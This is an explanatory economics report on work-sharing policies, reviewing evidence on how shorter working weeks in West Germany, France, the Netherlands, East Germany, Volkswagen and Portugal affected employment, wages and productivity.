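If employers wanted the same total hours as before, a one-hour cut would add about 2.6% to employment. The rise in hourly labour cost reduces that gain by the percentage rise multiplied by the elasticity, so the cut creates jobs only if this product is below about 2.6%. With an elasticity of 1.5, hourly cost can rise by no more than 1.7%. Weekly pay would then have to fall from €800 to about €792. The employer could therefore make up €12 of the €20 that each worker would lose if pay fell in proportion to hours.

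In the table, the elasticity is given and pay is a choice. Marimon and Zilibotti (2000), in *Employment and distributional effects of restricting working time*, let both hiring and pay adjust. In their model, firms pay to recruit each worker, each extra hour of labour adds less to output than the one before, and workers bargain over wages. In the main version, a small cut from the week that workers and firms would freely choose raises employment slightly, and a large cut reduces it. Going from 40 hours to 35 raises employment by less than a quarter of a percentage point and reduces output by 9%. If total hours worked were fixed, the same cut would create 14% more jobs.

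Workers are still better off in this model, even when their weekly wage falls. Working less makes labour scarcer, which raises the value of each hour at the expense of profits, much as a cartel gains by restricting supply. This could explain why unions fought so hard for a policy that creates few jobs. The gain tends to disappear if capital can move to where it earns more, and overtime can also undo the cut in hours unless the state taxes it.

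Calmfors and Hoel (1989), in *Work Sharing, Employment and Shiftwork*, expected a shorter week to reduce employment even when plants can add a shift and spread their capital costs over more hours. In their model, a shorter week encourages firms to run their machines longer instead of hiring, while higher costs reduce output.

### The test in West German industry

Early statistical results were more encouraging. In several studies that tracked European manufacturing over time, a 1% cut in standard hours was accompanied by a 0.2% to 1% rise in employment, though other studies found no gain. Marimon and Zilibotti warn that the positive results may only reflect trends shared by hours and employment. When a whole country shortens its week at once, researchers also have no unaffected group for comparison.

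West Germany offered a better test because its industries shortened their weeks at different times and by different amounts. *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (Hunt, 1999) compared them from 1984 to 1994, using industry figures for employment and the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey of individuals, for hours and wages. The comparison would mislead if industries cut hours in response to how many workers they needed at the time. Hunt considers this unlikely for most of the cuts, because unions and employers had agreed all but the first cut in each industry in advance and could not renegotiate them.

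Actual hours fell almost one for one with standard hours, so employers did not simply replace the lost time with overtime. This is consistent with national figures, in which overtime equalled 3.7% of contract hours in both 1984 and 1994. About half of workers in a 1997 poll for an employers' institute said shorter hours had brought more overtime, but the poll is weaker evidence than the recorded hours.

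For each hour cut from the work week, real hourly wages rose by 2% to 2.4% more than in industries that kept their hours. A worker going from 40 hours to 39 needs a raise of about 2.5% to earn the same weekly pay, so the unions' claim of full compensation was nearly correct. Monthly earnings for workers on shorter weeks kept up with those of other workers, which grew by 14% in real terms over the decade. The comparison cannot show whether unions in all industries held back their wage demands to the same extent.

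The employment estimates are much less certain. Hunt concludes that work-sharing "may have reduced employment", but Marimon and Zilibotti cite an estimate from the same study that employment rose by 1.3% for each hour cut. That estimate is not statistically significant, and its sign changes with the specification, the level of detail in the data and the sex of the workers. They also report a more precise estimate that total hours worked fell by 2.4% for each hour cut. Since one hour is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, total hours fell by about as much as hours per worker, which leaves little room for new jobs. In the table above, full pay compensation has this effect when the elasticity is about 1.

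Börsch-Supan reviews several other German studies that used different data and also found employment effects close to zero. In one, cutting the working week from 40 hours to 37.5 reduced employment by 0.2%.

A simulation by the German Institute for Economic Research (DIW) in Berlin gave a very different result, with shorter hours adding 700,000 jobs, or 2.9% of employment, by 1990. The researchers assumed that higher productivity made up for half of the lost hours, and hourly wages in their model were only 1.2% higher than they would otherwise have been. Full pay compensation would have raised hourly wages by about 6%, because hours were 5.8% shorter by then. Labour therefore became cheaper in the simulation, and firms hired. Börsch-Supan rejects the result because it conflicts with the pay rises that Hunt measured. It does at least show how many jobs the unions might have hoped for if they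 had asked for much smaller raises.

Hunt also found that when a man's actual working week fell by an hour, his wife or partner, if she had a job, worked about 0.2 hours less. The cuts did not change whether women had jobs. Couples apparently wanted some of their free time together, so the shorter week slightly reduced the supply of labour beyond the workers it covered.

### Who lost their jobs in France

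The French cut of 1982 was nationwide, but it did not affect the few full-time workers who already had weeks of 36 to 39 hours. Crépon and Kramarz (2000), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not-Employed 39*, used these workers as a comparison group. Using the French labour force survey, they checked whether people with jobs in March 1981 were still employed in April 1982, two months after the law took effect.

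Of those who had worked 40 hours, 6.2% no longer had a job, compared with 3.2% of those on shorter weeks. After adjusting for education, experience, industry and similar differences, Crépon and Kramarz put the gap at 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points. Their estimate rose to about 4 points when they also allowed for the gap in earlier years, though they think this method may overstate the gap.

The comparison group is very small. Only 3.5% of the 4,448 workers in the sample, about 156 people, had short weeks, and 3.2% of that group is five people. The gap also varied before the law existed. Workers on 40 hours lost their jobs more often than those on short weeks in 1979 and 1980, by 1.4 and 2.3 points, but less often in 1981, by 1.8 points. On this evidence alone, chance could explain much of the 1982 figure.

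A second comparison makes it less likely that the result was due to chance. Many firms had not yet switched to 39 hours in April 1982, and Crépon and Kramarz followed their workers for two more years. Over that period, people still on 40 hours in 1982 were about 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs than people already on 39. The gap was smaller or absent for most groups followed from later years. The comparison is valid only if late-switching firms were not doing worse than others in the same industry and size class. Crépon and Kramarz argue that industry-wide agreements mostly determined when firms switched, which is plausible for large manufacturers but less so for shops and services, where such agreements were rarer.

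The minimum wage explains much of the pattern. The government had raised it by 5% in July 1981, and the 1982 decree then guaranteed that anyone already working 40 hours at the minimum would keep the same monthly pay for 39. Together, the two changes raised the hourly cost of these workers by about 7.5% in a year. The guarantee did not cover new recruits, who earned about 100 francs a month less for the same job, so employers could save money by replacing existing minimum-wage workers with new ones. The estimated job loss was 8.4 points among low-wage workers and only marginally significant among better-paid workers.

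More than 90% of French workers kept their monthly pay, but only minimum-wage workers had a legal guarantee. Employers of better-paid staff could recover the cost later through smaller raises, and in 1982 the government temporarily froze wages.

These figures count people who lost their jobs, and employers had a reason to replace them, so the figures don't measure the fall in the number of jobs. To estimate that fall, Crépon and Kramarz use a finding that shrinking French establishments typically hire three people for every four who leave. Dividing the low-wage estimate by four gives a net loss of about 2% of jobs in that group. The same division would turn the 2.4 to 4 points for all workers into 0.6% to 1%. Both estimates are rough, since a law that rewards replacement could have made the ratio quite different in 1982. A survey by the French statistical institute, which Marimon and Zilibotti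 cite, found a small gain in employment. The published version of the study, *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (Crépon and Kramarz, 2002), adds people who worked more than 40 hours to the affected group and again finds that affected workers were more likely to lose their jobs.

### Effort and small cuts

One defence of work-sharing is that these cuts were too small to test it. People can do 40 hours' work in 39 by taking fewer breaks or working a little faster, so employers don't need to hire. A cut of five hours at once would be too large to make up this way.

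Some evidence supports the first half of this. Börsch-Supan reports estimates by the German Council of Economic Advisers that a 2.5% cut in hours raises productivity by 1% to 1.8%, which makes up for roughly 40% to 70% of the lost time. In the 1997 poll, 53% of workers said that shorter hours had meant more strain, and only 13% had seen new hiring. To keep output constant after a one-hour cut in the working week, an employer with 1,000 workers needs 26 more people if productivity doesn't change, but only 11 if it rises by 1.4%.

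But extra effort also reduces the damage from full pay compensation, because the employer gets more for each hour. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment would fall to 994 instead of 987. Extra effort therefore explains why German employment hardly changed, and gives no reason to expect that a larger cut in hours would have raised it. A sudden move from 40 hours to 35 at full pay raises hourly pay by 14%. If extra effort can't make up for the lost hours, it can't cover that increase either. Crépon and Kramarz conclude that even when the week was cut by a single hour, productivity did not rise enough to pay for the compensation.

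### The Dutch exchange of pay for hours

The other defence of work-sharing is that Germany and France undermined it by raising hourly pay, while the Netherlands kept hourly pay unchanged. In the table, cutting the working week by one hour at the same hourly pay creates more than 20 jobs per 1,000 at every elasticity shown, if firms are not using overtime and can find suitable workers.

Dutch negotiated wages rose by 5% to 15% a year in the 1970s but never by more than 5% a year after 1982, according to *Wassenaar Agreement marks turning point for labour market* (Langenberg and van der Zwan, 2007). According to the International Institute of Social History's *Polder Model*, real wages fell a further 4% after the agreement and the number of jobs grew by 8%, but unemployment hardly fell. By 2006 the Netherlands had 2.5 million more people in work than in 1982.

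It is hard to credit the shorter full-time week with much of this. The economy began to recover within a year of the agreement, and lower wages would have encouraged hiring at any length of week. Agreed working time fell by almost 6% between 1980 and 1985, but it had already fallen by more than 8% between 1970 and 1975 (Plantenga and Dur, 1998, *Working time reduction in the Netherlands*). The sociologist Jelle Visser found that part-time work made up three quarters of the new jobs after 1983. Many of these jobs went to women entering the labour market. Part-timers accept part-time pay, so their shorter hours do not require employers to raise everyone else's hourly pay. This spread paid work over more people, mainly by adding part-time jobs, with much less change in existing full-time ones.

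Dutch unions estimated in 1988 that shorter weeks had created 160,000 jobs in six years, but employers disputed the figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cutting hours didn't help the jobless* quotes an economist at a small-business research institute who said some small firms had closed earlier on Fridays because hiring someone for one afternoon wasn't worth the trouble. *Korter werken, minder werk*, an article in the Dutch economics journal ESB, notes that little solid research supports the widespread belief that the policy succeeded. No study of the Dutch case separates the effect of shorter hours from that of wages, as Hunt's comparison of industries does for Germany.

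The agreement does show that unions will sometimes give up pay for shorter hours. In Calmfors's model, if workers and hours are perfect substitutes, a union never lowers both the wage and working time in response to a recession caused by rising costs. Dutch unions came close to doing so in 1982, when inflation was high, firms were losing money and the deal included the condition about costs. But they were giving up future raises, which members accept more easily than a cut in current pay. Volkswagen's workers faced the harder choice in 1993, when the company proposed a 28.8-hour week with lower annual pay as an alternative to mass dismissals.

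## Work-sharing in collapsing industries: East Germany and Volkswagen, 1990 to 2006

The European cuts of the 1980s mostly took an hour or two off the working week. In the early 1990s Germany tried much deeper cuts where work was disappearing. By April 1991 about a quarter of East German workers were on short time, and on average they had lost more than half their hours. Less than three years later Volkswagen, with about 30,000 more workers than it expected to need, cut its working week by a fifth. Volkswagen avoided mass dismissals, but most of the East German jobs disappeared anyway.

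### Short-time pay for jobs that would not return

East Germany adopted the West German mark on 1 July 1990, three months before the two countries united. Its firms suddenly had to pay wages in a strong currency and compete with Western products, and output fell by about 30% between 1989 and 1991. The number of people with jobs fell from about 9.7 million in November 1989 to just under 7 million in August 1991 (Schuldt 1991, *Die Entwicklung auf dem Arbeitsmarkt in den neuen Bundesländern*).

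East Germany got short-time pay on the same day as the new currency, with looser rules than in the West. Ordinary short-time pay covered temporary losses of work. Since 1988, West German law had also allowed "structural" short-time pay for jobs that would not survive, to spread mass dismissals over a longer period. This was available only if the whole industry was in crisis and the local labour market was exceptionally weak. A special rule treated both conditions as met everywhere in East Germany (Völkel 1997, *Kurzarbeit in den neuen Bundesländern*). A firm that lost work because of the currency union could therefore claim even if nobody expected the jobs to come back.

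The federal employment agency also reimbursed employers for all the health and pension contributions they owed for workers on short time. An idle worker therefore cost the firm very little, unless a union contract required the firm to top up the benefit. Under today's rules, firms pay these contributions themselves.

Some workers had no hours at all, an arrangement called *Kurzarbeit Null*, or zero-hours short time. The share of short-time workers who had lost more than three quarters of their hours rose from 12% in September 1990 to 26% in March 1991 (Büchel and Pannenberg 1992, *Erwerbsbiographische Folgerisiken von Kurzarbeit und Arbeitslosigkeit*). Without a top-up, someone on zero hours received the same share of lost pay as an unemployed person. Top-ups under union contracts could raise the total to as much as 92% of previous net pay. People on zero hours had no work to share, but they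 kept their contracts and were not counted as unemployed.

Officials used short-time pay partly because it needed little administration, and East Germany was still building its employment offices. A firm sent in a list of names and paid the workers itself, so officials did not have to assess each person. The labour research institute IZA adds that the state wanted to sell the firms, and that the workforce was often their most valuable asset.

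The number of short-time workers passed 1.7 million within three months and peaked at 2,018,907 in April 1991. Nearly two thirds of them worked for firms owned by the Treuhandanstalt, the state agency privatising East German industry. Short-time workers had lost about half their hours on average, so the missing work amounted to roughly a million full-time jobs. East Germany had 808,000 registered unemployed at the end of March, so unemployment could have more than doubled if firms had dismissed people instead. The employment agency spent DM 10 billion on the scheme in the East in 1991, including DM 2.9 billion to reimburse employers' contributions.

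### When the special rule ended

The rule was due to expire on 30 June 1991. In June the government extended it to the end of the year, but by then several firms had already given workers notice. The number of people on short time fell by 290,000 in July and another 160,000 in August. After the rule lapsed, the number halved to 520,000 in January 1992.

Industrial employment fell fastest at the same two points. Mining and manufacturing lost 346,000 jobs in the third quarter of 1991 and 341,000 in the first quarter of 1992, according to official figures reprinted by the Arbeitsgruppe Alternative Wirtschaftspolitik, a group of German economists. Losses in every other quarter up to early 1994 were much smaller. The timing suggests that short-time pay had been delaying dismissals. Short-time pay cannot explain all of the dismissals, because an agreement protecting metalworkers from dismissal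 also ended in 1991 and the Treuhandanstalt was cutting staff as it sold firms. By early 1994 industry employed 676,000 people, down from 2.07 million three years earlier.

Short-time pay supported some people until they found other work. Völkel (1993), in *Neue Bundesländer*, reports that just over a fifth of those who had been on short time still had their jobs in November 1992. For another two fifths, the scheme had bridged the gap to a new job. Neither was true of the remaining two fifths or so.

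The government moved many people into job-creation schemes, retraining and early retirement, which was available from about age 57. About half a million people took part in job-creation or training programmes during 1991. Short-time work declined as these alternatives became available, partly because workers moved from one form of public support to another.

Büchel and Pannenberg tested whether short-time work left people better placed than unemployment did. Using a survey of East Germans who had full-time jobs in June 1990, they followed 646 who then went on short time and 214 who became unemployed. The comparison is fairer than it would be in a normal recession because the two groups had similar personal characteristics. Which group a worker ended up in depended more on the employer, since large firms tended to use short time and small ones tended to dismiss people.

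By spring 1991, among those still available for work, about a third of the short-time workers and about a third of the unemployed had a permanent full-time job. But three quarters of the short-time workers who had one were back at their old firm, while almost all the unemployed who had one were with a new employer. So only about 8% of the short-time workers had moved to a full-time job elsewhere, compared with nearly a third of the unemployed. Some short-time workers were probably waiting for their old jobs to return. Short-time workers were also less likely than the unemployed to go into training, and training was associated with a better chance of finding work.

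Returning to the old firm had one clear advantage. Only a quarter of the short-time workers who regained a full-time job had to accept one requiring less training than before, compared with almost half of the unemployed. This difference disappeared among people who changed employers. Büchel and Pannenberg conclude that short-time work was appropriate only where the firm offered a longer-term prospect of employment. But they followed people for only nine months, and the survey ended around the peak of the programme. They also did not test how the scheme affected incomes, or whether it gave the government the time it needed to set up alternatives.

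Structural short-time pay remained available after the special rule lapsed, though firms had to meet the stricter conditions that applied in the West. Klodt and Schmidt (1995) urged the government to abolish it by the end of 1997.

### Workers' careers after short time

*Short-time Work and Unemployment* (Schäper, Wrohlich and Zinn, 2026) uses data from 1984 to 2023 from the German Socio-Economic Panel, the yearly survey that Hunt also used. It matches 1,861 people who went on short time with workers who never did so while in the survey. The two workers in each pair were the same age and had a job in the same year, with similar pay, hours, firm size and employment over the previous three years. The paper then compares how each person's situation changed over the next five years. It does the same for 3,628 people who lost their jobs through dismissal or a plant closure.

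| Difference from matched workers, all periods | After short time | After job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a job, second year | 2.6 points lower | 23.5 points lower |
| Chance of having a job, fifth year | 8.1 points lower | 15.5 points lower |
| Hourly pay, first year | 3.7% lower | 10.4% lower |
| Hourly pay, fifth year | No significant difference | 11.6% lower |

The averages combine very different periods. Employment losses after short time occurred mainly between 1985 and 2005, and in those years mainly among East Germans. During the 2008–09 financial crisis and the pandemic, short time had close to zero effect on employment. Longer spells on short time cannot explain the worse results after reunification, because spells were longer in the later crises. Job loss was also more damaging in the earlier period, lowering the chance of having a job by almost 50 percentage points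 in the first year and about 20 points after five years.

Schäper and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the kind of shock, since keeping a job is less useful when the employer is shrinking for good than when it recovers. The workers also differed. In the earlier period, people about to go on short time earned €10.44 an hour in real terms, not much more than the €9.57 earned by people about to lose their jobs. By the pandemic, short time had come to cover people with much more secure positions, and the figures were €18.21 and €12.98.

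The study cannot show what effect short time had in East Germany in 1991. The survey began in the East only in 1990, and the matching required several years of earlier data, so the first East Germans in the sample went on short time in 1993 or later. By then the number of short-time workers had fallen about 90 percent from its peak. The sample for 1985 to 2005 contains 541 people on short time, about 160 of them in the East.

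The matching has another weakness for these years because the data do not record these workers' industries. A worker in a dying textile mill could be paired with someone in a growing business, so part of the measured harm may come from the industry's decline rather than the short-time scheme. Comparing short-time workers with people who never went on short time is also a demanding test of the scheme, since many short-time workers might otherwise have lost their jobs at once. The smaller loss after short time does not prove that the scheme protected people, because the two groups differed from the start. When the researchers used a smaller sample linked to official employment records and adjusted for differences between firms, they found no significant effect of short time on employment.

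### Volkswagen's alternative to dismissals

In autumn 1993 Volkswagen's managers told the works council that about a third of the more than 100,000 jobs in its six West German plants would be surplus by the end of 1995. Car sales had collapsed, and the company expected productivity to keep rising, so a recovery in sales would not restore all the jobs.

*New Approaches to Working Time Policy in Germany* (Seifert and Trinczek, 2000) explains why the usual remedies would not work. Volkswagen was already using short-time work, but its entitlement would run out during 1994, and continuing until then would have cost about DM 500 million in top-ups and social contributions. Only 2,400 workers were 55 or older, too few for early retirement to solve the problem. Dismissing 30,000 people would have cost billions in severance pay when the company was short of cash. German dismissal rules also tend to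 protect older workers with long service, so Volkswagen would have lost many of its younger workers.

Peter Hartz, the new head of personnel, proposed cutting everyone's hours by 20% instead. The company and the metalworkers' union IG Metall signed a two-year agreement in December. According to the EU agency Eurofound, the agreement reduced the working week from 36 hours to 28.8 and ruled out redundancies while it was in force.

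Cutting 100,000 workers' hours by a fifth is equivalent to cutting 20,000 full-time jobs, about two thirds of the expected surplus. Natural turnover, early retirement and expiring contracts removed about 5,000 more jobs. Orders also picked up in 1994, and the average week actually worked ranged from 29.2 to 32.6 hours across the plants. The agreement therefore did not have to absorb the whole surplus managers had predicted. No similar company kept its old week under the same conditions, so it is impossible to say exactly how many dismissals the shorter week prevented.

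### Keeping the monthly pay packet intact

IG Metall accepted lower annual pay but insisted that gross monthly pay stay the same. Workers paid rent and loans by the month, and unemployment benefit also depended on monthly earnings. If monthly pay had been 100 before, a 20% cut would have reduced it to 80. Volkswagen and the union filled the gap in three main ways:

- They spread the annual bonus, worth 96% of a month's pay, over twelve months. That added about 8.
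- They used raises that workers had already won or expected to win. These included a delayed 3.5% increase, 2.8% for an earlier planned cut to 35 hours, a further 1%, and about 2% from Volkswagen. Together they added almost 8.
- Part of the holiday bonus and compensation for giving up some days off supplied most of the remaining 4 or so.

Workers kept their monthly pay by giving up bonuses and future raises. Seifert and Trinczek put the loss at about 16% of gross annual income. The Independent reported a 10% fall in the annual wage bill, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported a pay cut of about 10%. The 16% figure may include raises that workers would otherwise have received.

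Hourly pay at Volkswagen rose by 5% if annual pay fell by 16%, and by 12.5% if it fell by 10%. Full pay compensation would have required a 25% rise. Workers therefore lost between half and four fifths of the pay for the hours cut, whereas German unions in the 1980s had won almost full compensation for much smaller cuts. Hartz expected the agreement to save DM 1.6 billion in 1994. An analyst at Société Générale objected that labour cost per car had still gone up, which is plausible because the wage bill fell by less than hours did.

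In 1995 Seifert, Trinczek and their colleagues surveyed 2,767 employees at three plants. Almost half were satisfied with the arrangement and 16% were dissatisfied. Workers named job security most often as an advantage, and 92% named lower income as a disadvantage. Only 1% wanted an even shorter week, while 46% wanted to return to longer hours and higher pay. Coping with the lost income was difficult for 43%, and for 60% of those with more than two children. These answers suggest that most workers accepted the cut to keep their jobs, and that few would have chosen it otherwise.

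### The return to longer hours

The 28.8-hour week formally remained in place for more than a decade, but actual hours soon differed from it. When the two sides renewed the agreement in 1995, workers accepted an extra 1.2 unpaid hours a week and lower overtime premiums. Managers could schedule up to 38.8 hours a week in busy periods and balance them with time off later. From 1998, workers at the main plant in Wolfsburg averaged 36 hours a week because demand was strong. The agreed week increasingly served as a basis for calculating pay.

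Volkswagen still paid more than other metal companies in the region and wanted to close the gap. In 2004 IG Metall accepted a pay freeze and lower pay scales for new recruits in return for job security until 2011. In June 2006 the company demanded a 35-hour week without extra pay and threatened to cut 20,000 jobs. By the end of September about 13,000 employees had agreed to retire early or leave.

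The settlement that month let Volkswagen lengthen the working week to 33 hours in production and 34 in administration without raising monthly pay, according to Eurofound's *Union agrees to more working hours to safeguard jobs at Volkswagen* (2006). A production worker who moved from 28.8 hours to 33 for the same monthly pay earned about 13% less per hour, and the company could make the same number of cars with about 13% fewer people.

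In return, Volkswagen promised to keep building the Golf and one other model in Wolfsburg, set production volumes for all six plants, and offered 1,250 training places a year. It also improved profit-sharing and made a one-off payment of €6,279 per employee into the pension fund. For someone working an extra 4.2 hours a week for 45 weeks, that was about €33 per additional hour in the first year. IG Metall, which had accepted shorter hours in 1993 to save jobs, now accepted longer hours for the same purpose. By 2006 Volkswagen's problem was its hourly labour cost, which a shorter week could reduce only if pay fell by more than hours did.

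### Why the two cases ended differently

At worst, about a third of Volkswagen's workers were surplus, and people still wanted its cars. The company needed to keep a skilled workforce together until sales improved and natural turnover reduced the rest of the surplus. Its workers could also afford the pay cut, since they still earned an average of DM 60,500 in 1994, about 12% more than the average German employee.

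East German industry lost two thirds of its jobs between early 1991 and early 1994. If everyone employed there at the start had shared the full-time work that remained at the end, each would have worked about 13 hours a week. Keeping weekly pay unchanged would have roughly tripled hourly labor costs in firms that already could not compete. Paying people only for the hours they worked would have left them with a third of their wages, and public funds would have had to supply most of their income indefinitely.

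Many of these workers also needed new employers and skills. Short-time work kept them attached to firms that had no work for them to return to, and Büchel and Pannenberg think much of what the workers had learned there was of limited use elsewhere. Retraining could help, but only if other firms were hiring. Volkswagen's workers, by contrast, could use the same skills in the same plants when orders recovered.

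The Volkswagen model spread, and by the winter of 1997–98 about 10% of German companies with works councils had cut hours to protect jobs. Seifert and Trinczek expected cuts as deep as Volkswagen's to appeal mainly to companies in difficulty, because a firm running at full capacity would have to hire or pay overtime to replace the lost hours. They also thought low-paid workers were poor candidates. A company agreement can share out only that company's work, so it cannot help people whose employer has already closed.

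## Laws that shortened the working week, 1996 to 2026

Unlike Volkswagen's agreement, a law can shorten the working week at every employer at once, including those that would never agree to it. More than ten countries have passed such a law since 1996. France's 35-hour week is the best known, but it is also one of the hardest to learn from because the government cut payroll taxes at the same time.

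### France's 35-hour week

French unemployment stood at a record 12.5% when the Socialists unexpectedly won the parliamentary election of spring 1997. They had promised a 35-hour week, and the labour minister, Martine Aubry, introduced it in two laws. The first, in June 1998, lowered standard hours from 39 to 35, starting in January 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees and in January 2002 for smaller ones. It also reduced payroll taxes for firms that moved early, if they cut hours by 10% and raised employment by 6%. The second, in 2000, dropped the hiring condition and gave permanent tax cuts, concentrated on workers paid near the minimum wage, to any firm with a 35-hour agreement.

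Askenazy (2013), in *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012*, gives the government advisers' calculation. Paying the same for 35 hours as for 39 raises hourly pay by 11.4%. They expected higher productivity to offset a third of this, leaving 7.6%, and tax cuts to offset another three percentage points, leaving 4.6%. Pay freezes and cheaper new recruits were supposed to offset the rest. The advisers had accepted the economists' objection that higher labour costs destroy jobs, and they tried to design the law to offset the increase.

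Public money could cover only part of the cost without adding to the deficit. When a shorter week creates a job, the state saves an unemployment benefit and collects more tax, and it can pass that money to employers. Gubian, Jugnot and colleagues (2004), in *Les effets de la RTT sur l'emploi*, worked out the largest rise in hourly pay that leaves both firms and the state no worse off. For a small cut in hours it is

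rise in hourly pay = cut in hours × [*p* + *b*(1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)/(1 − *t*)]

Here *p* is the share of the lost hours that productivity makes up, *b* is the unemployment benefit as a share of the wage, *a* is the number of people each new job draws into the labour market, and *t* is the rate of workers' contributions and income tax. With the French values (0.33, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.22), the bracket comes to about 0.57. Workers could therefore get back a little over half of the pay for the hours they lost, and full pay compensation meant that someone had to cover the rest.

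In return, employers got more flexibility. They could count working time by the year, with full-time work set at 1,600 hours, and schedule 25 hours in a slack week and 45 in a busy one without paying overtime. Managers with real control over their time could work up to 217 days a year, with no limit on hours. Some employers also changed what counted as work. For example, supermarkets stopped counting cashiers' three-minute hourly breaks, which reduced a nominal four-hour cut to 2.25 hours. Across the private sector, hours fell by 5% to 6%, or about two hours a week, half of what the law appeared to require.

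The law also left France with several minimum wages, which the French called *les SMICs* after the acronym for the minimum wage. A minimum-wage worker who moved from 39 hours to 35 received a bonus worth four hours' pay, so her monthly pay did not fall. The value of the bonus depended on when her firm had switched, so people in identical jobs could have different legal minimums.

A conservative government loosened the system in 2003 and 2004 but kept the legal threshold at 35 hours. It extended the tax cuts to all firms, whatever their hours, and raised the yearly overtime allowance from 130 hours to 220. A small firm could now stay at 39 hours by using four hours of overtime a week, at little extra cost. Few firms that had already switched went back, because they wanted to keep their flexible schedules.

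### The argument over 350,000 jobs

Forecasters initially predicted a gain of 700,000 jobs, according to an inquiry by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Supporters of the law now cite half that number. *L'évaluation sous tension* (2023) notes that this lower figure comes from Dares, the labour ministry's own statistics service. Gubian and colleagues, who worked at Dares, explain how it reached the figure.

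Gubian and colleagues compared establishments that had switched to 35 hours with similar ones still on 39. Between the end of 1996 and the end of 2001, employment grew by 18% at the early, subsidised establishments and by 6% in the comparison group. Some of that gap arose because growing firms were keener to sign up. After adjusting for size, industry and earlier growth, the researchers estimated that switching raised employment by 6% to 7% at firms that took the early subsidies, and by about half that at firms that moved early without them. Applying rates like these to all the firms that had switched gives an estimate of nearly 350,000 jobs between 1998 and 2002.

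Even this number is small beside the 2 million jobs that France added between 1997 and 2002, according to the minutes of the same Assemblée nationale inquiry. It is also far lower than simple division would give. France had about 17 million private-sector employees, and giving 5% to 6% of their hours to new workers would have required roughly a million hires.

The bigger difficulty is that the subsidised firms had to promise to raise employment by at least 6% to get the subsidy, and the researchers found an increase of about 6%. The result may show mainly that firms hire when the state pays them to. In a model of the French economy that Gubian and colleagues describe, cutting the week by one hour at unchanged hourly pay adds 308,000 jobs over five years. Raising hourly pay to keep monthly pay the same removes 145,000 of them. Each one-point cut in employers' contributions adds 56,000 jobs,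 so a three-point cut adds about 170,000, enough to offset the jobs lost to full pay compensation. A simple comparison of firms that got both the shorter week and the tax cut cannot separate the two effects.

Two later studies used different comparisons and found no gain in jobs. *The 35-hour workweek in France* (Estevão and Sá, 2008) compared employees of large firms, which had to adopt the shorter week in 2000, with employees of small firms, which had until 2002. Total employment did not change, but turnover rose as firms shed workers who had become more expensive. Askenazy objects that many large firms had not switched by 2000, some small ones had, and the business cycle affected the two groups differently.

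Chemin and Wasmer (2009), in *Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws to Build a Difference-in-Differences Estimation Strategy*, compared Alsace and Moselle with the rest of France. People who work there have two more public holidays, a legacy of German rule from 1871 to 1918. Employers in the region counted those days towards the 35-hour week and so cut hours by less. If shorter hours created jobs, employment should have grown more slowly there, but it did not. This is a weak test because the difference in hours was so small. The full reduction of four hours a week is about 23 working days a year, and two days are less than a tenth of that. Even perfect work-sharing would have opened an employment gap of under 1%, which a survey could easily miss.

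### Taking the tax cuts out

*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, July 2026) is the best attempt to separate the two parts of the policy. It uses payroll and tax records to compare firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 with firms that had 10 to 18. By 2001 the law had shortened the average week in the larger firms by about two hours and reduced their total hours by 6%, but had not changed the number of jobs.

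They then used the fact that the shorter week mainly affected firms with many full-time staff, while the tax cuts mainly helped firms with many low-paid staff. A firm whose employees were all well paid and full time therefore had to cut hours with almost no tax relief. In firms close to this description, the law reduced employment by about 4%. A calculation using all the firms also found that, without the tax cuts, the shorter week would have reduced employment by 4% and total hours by 9.5%. The tax cuts offset about 60% of the rise in hourly pay and saved those jobs, at a gross cost to the state of 63% of a year's wage per job.

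The sign of this result is more certain than its size. The same method implies that firms which adopted the 35-hour week because of the law shortened their average week by 5.7 hours, although the law required a cut of only four. Part of the excess may come from a shift towards part-time jobs, which Carry and colleagues mention in an earlier version of the paper, *Working Time Reduction, Employment, and Productivity*. On the other hand, many of the larger firms had not switched by 2001 and some of the smaller ones had, so the 4% probably understates the effect of a complete switch without tax cuts.

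This does not settle the dispute with Dares over the total, but both sets of results are consistent with most of the benefit coming from the tax cuts. Askenazy reports a rough calculation, extrapolated from earlier payroll tax cuts, in which the tax relief alone would account for 200,000 to 300,000 jobs. He considers this estimate fragile because most firms on 35 hours were large and had few minimum-wage workers.

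Under the whole package, firms employed more managers and professionals and fewer people in other jobs. The two changes were about equal, so total employment did not change. The policy was meant to help the unemployed, but it seems to have helped the people with the most qualifications.

### Portugal without subsidies

Portugal shortened its working week at nearly the same time and gave employers nothing in return. In 1990 the government, unions and employers had agreed to cut the week to 40 hours by 1995 through collective bargaining, but most collective agreements did not reach that target. A new Socialist government then imposed the cut with a law of December 1996, which lowered the limit from 44 hours to 42 in 1997 and to 40 in 1998, and forbade employers to reduce monthly pay.

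Raposo and van Ours, in *How Working Time Reduction Affects Employment and Earnings* (2008), followed the workers whose hours the law cut. Their hourly wages rose enough to keep monthly earnings about constant, and they were no more likely to lose their jobs. In a separate study, Raposo and van Ours found that employment grew faster in the local industries that the law affected most.

Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024), in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, reached a less cheerful conclusion by looking at firms. They compared 58,387 firms that had at least one employee above 40 hours with 15,225 that had none, from 1994 to 2000. In the affected firms:

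- actual hours fell by 2.4 a week, with no increase in overtime
- hourly pay rose by 6.1%
- employment fell by 2%, and total hours by 9%
- sales fell by 4%, and sales per hour rose by 4.4%

The two results are compatible. Portuguese law made dismissal difficult, so firms shrank by hiring fewer people. This doesn't show up in a study that follows existing employees, because the people who lost out were applicants who were not hired.

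Total hours fell by about 1.5% for each 1% rise in hourly pay. At that elasticity, a labour-demand calculation predicts job losses. Productivity gains offset roughly 70% of the rise in hourly pay, which limited the effect on jobs.

The 2% is less certain than its small margin of error suggests. The unaffected firms were more productive, and more than half of them were in the Lisbon area, compared with a quarter of the affected ones. Employment had been growing slightly faster in the affected firms before the law, though this would make the reversal in 1997 look more like an effect of the law. An earlier version by Lopes and Tondini, also called *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, found only a small and statistically insignificant loss of jobs. It also found that firms had raised their prices, but the later version did not.

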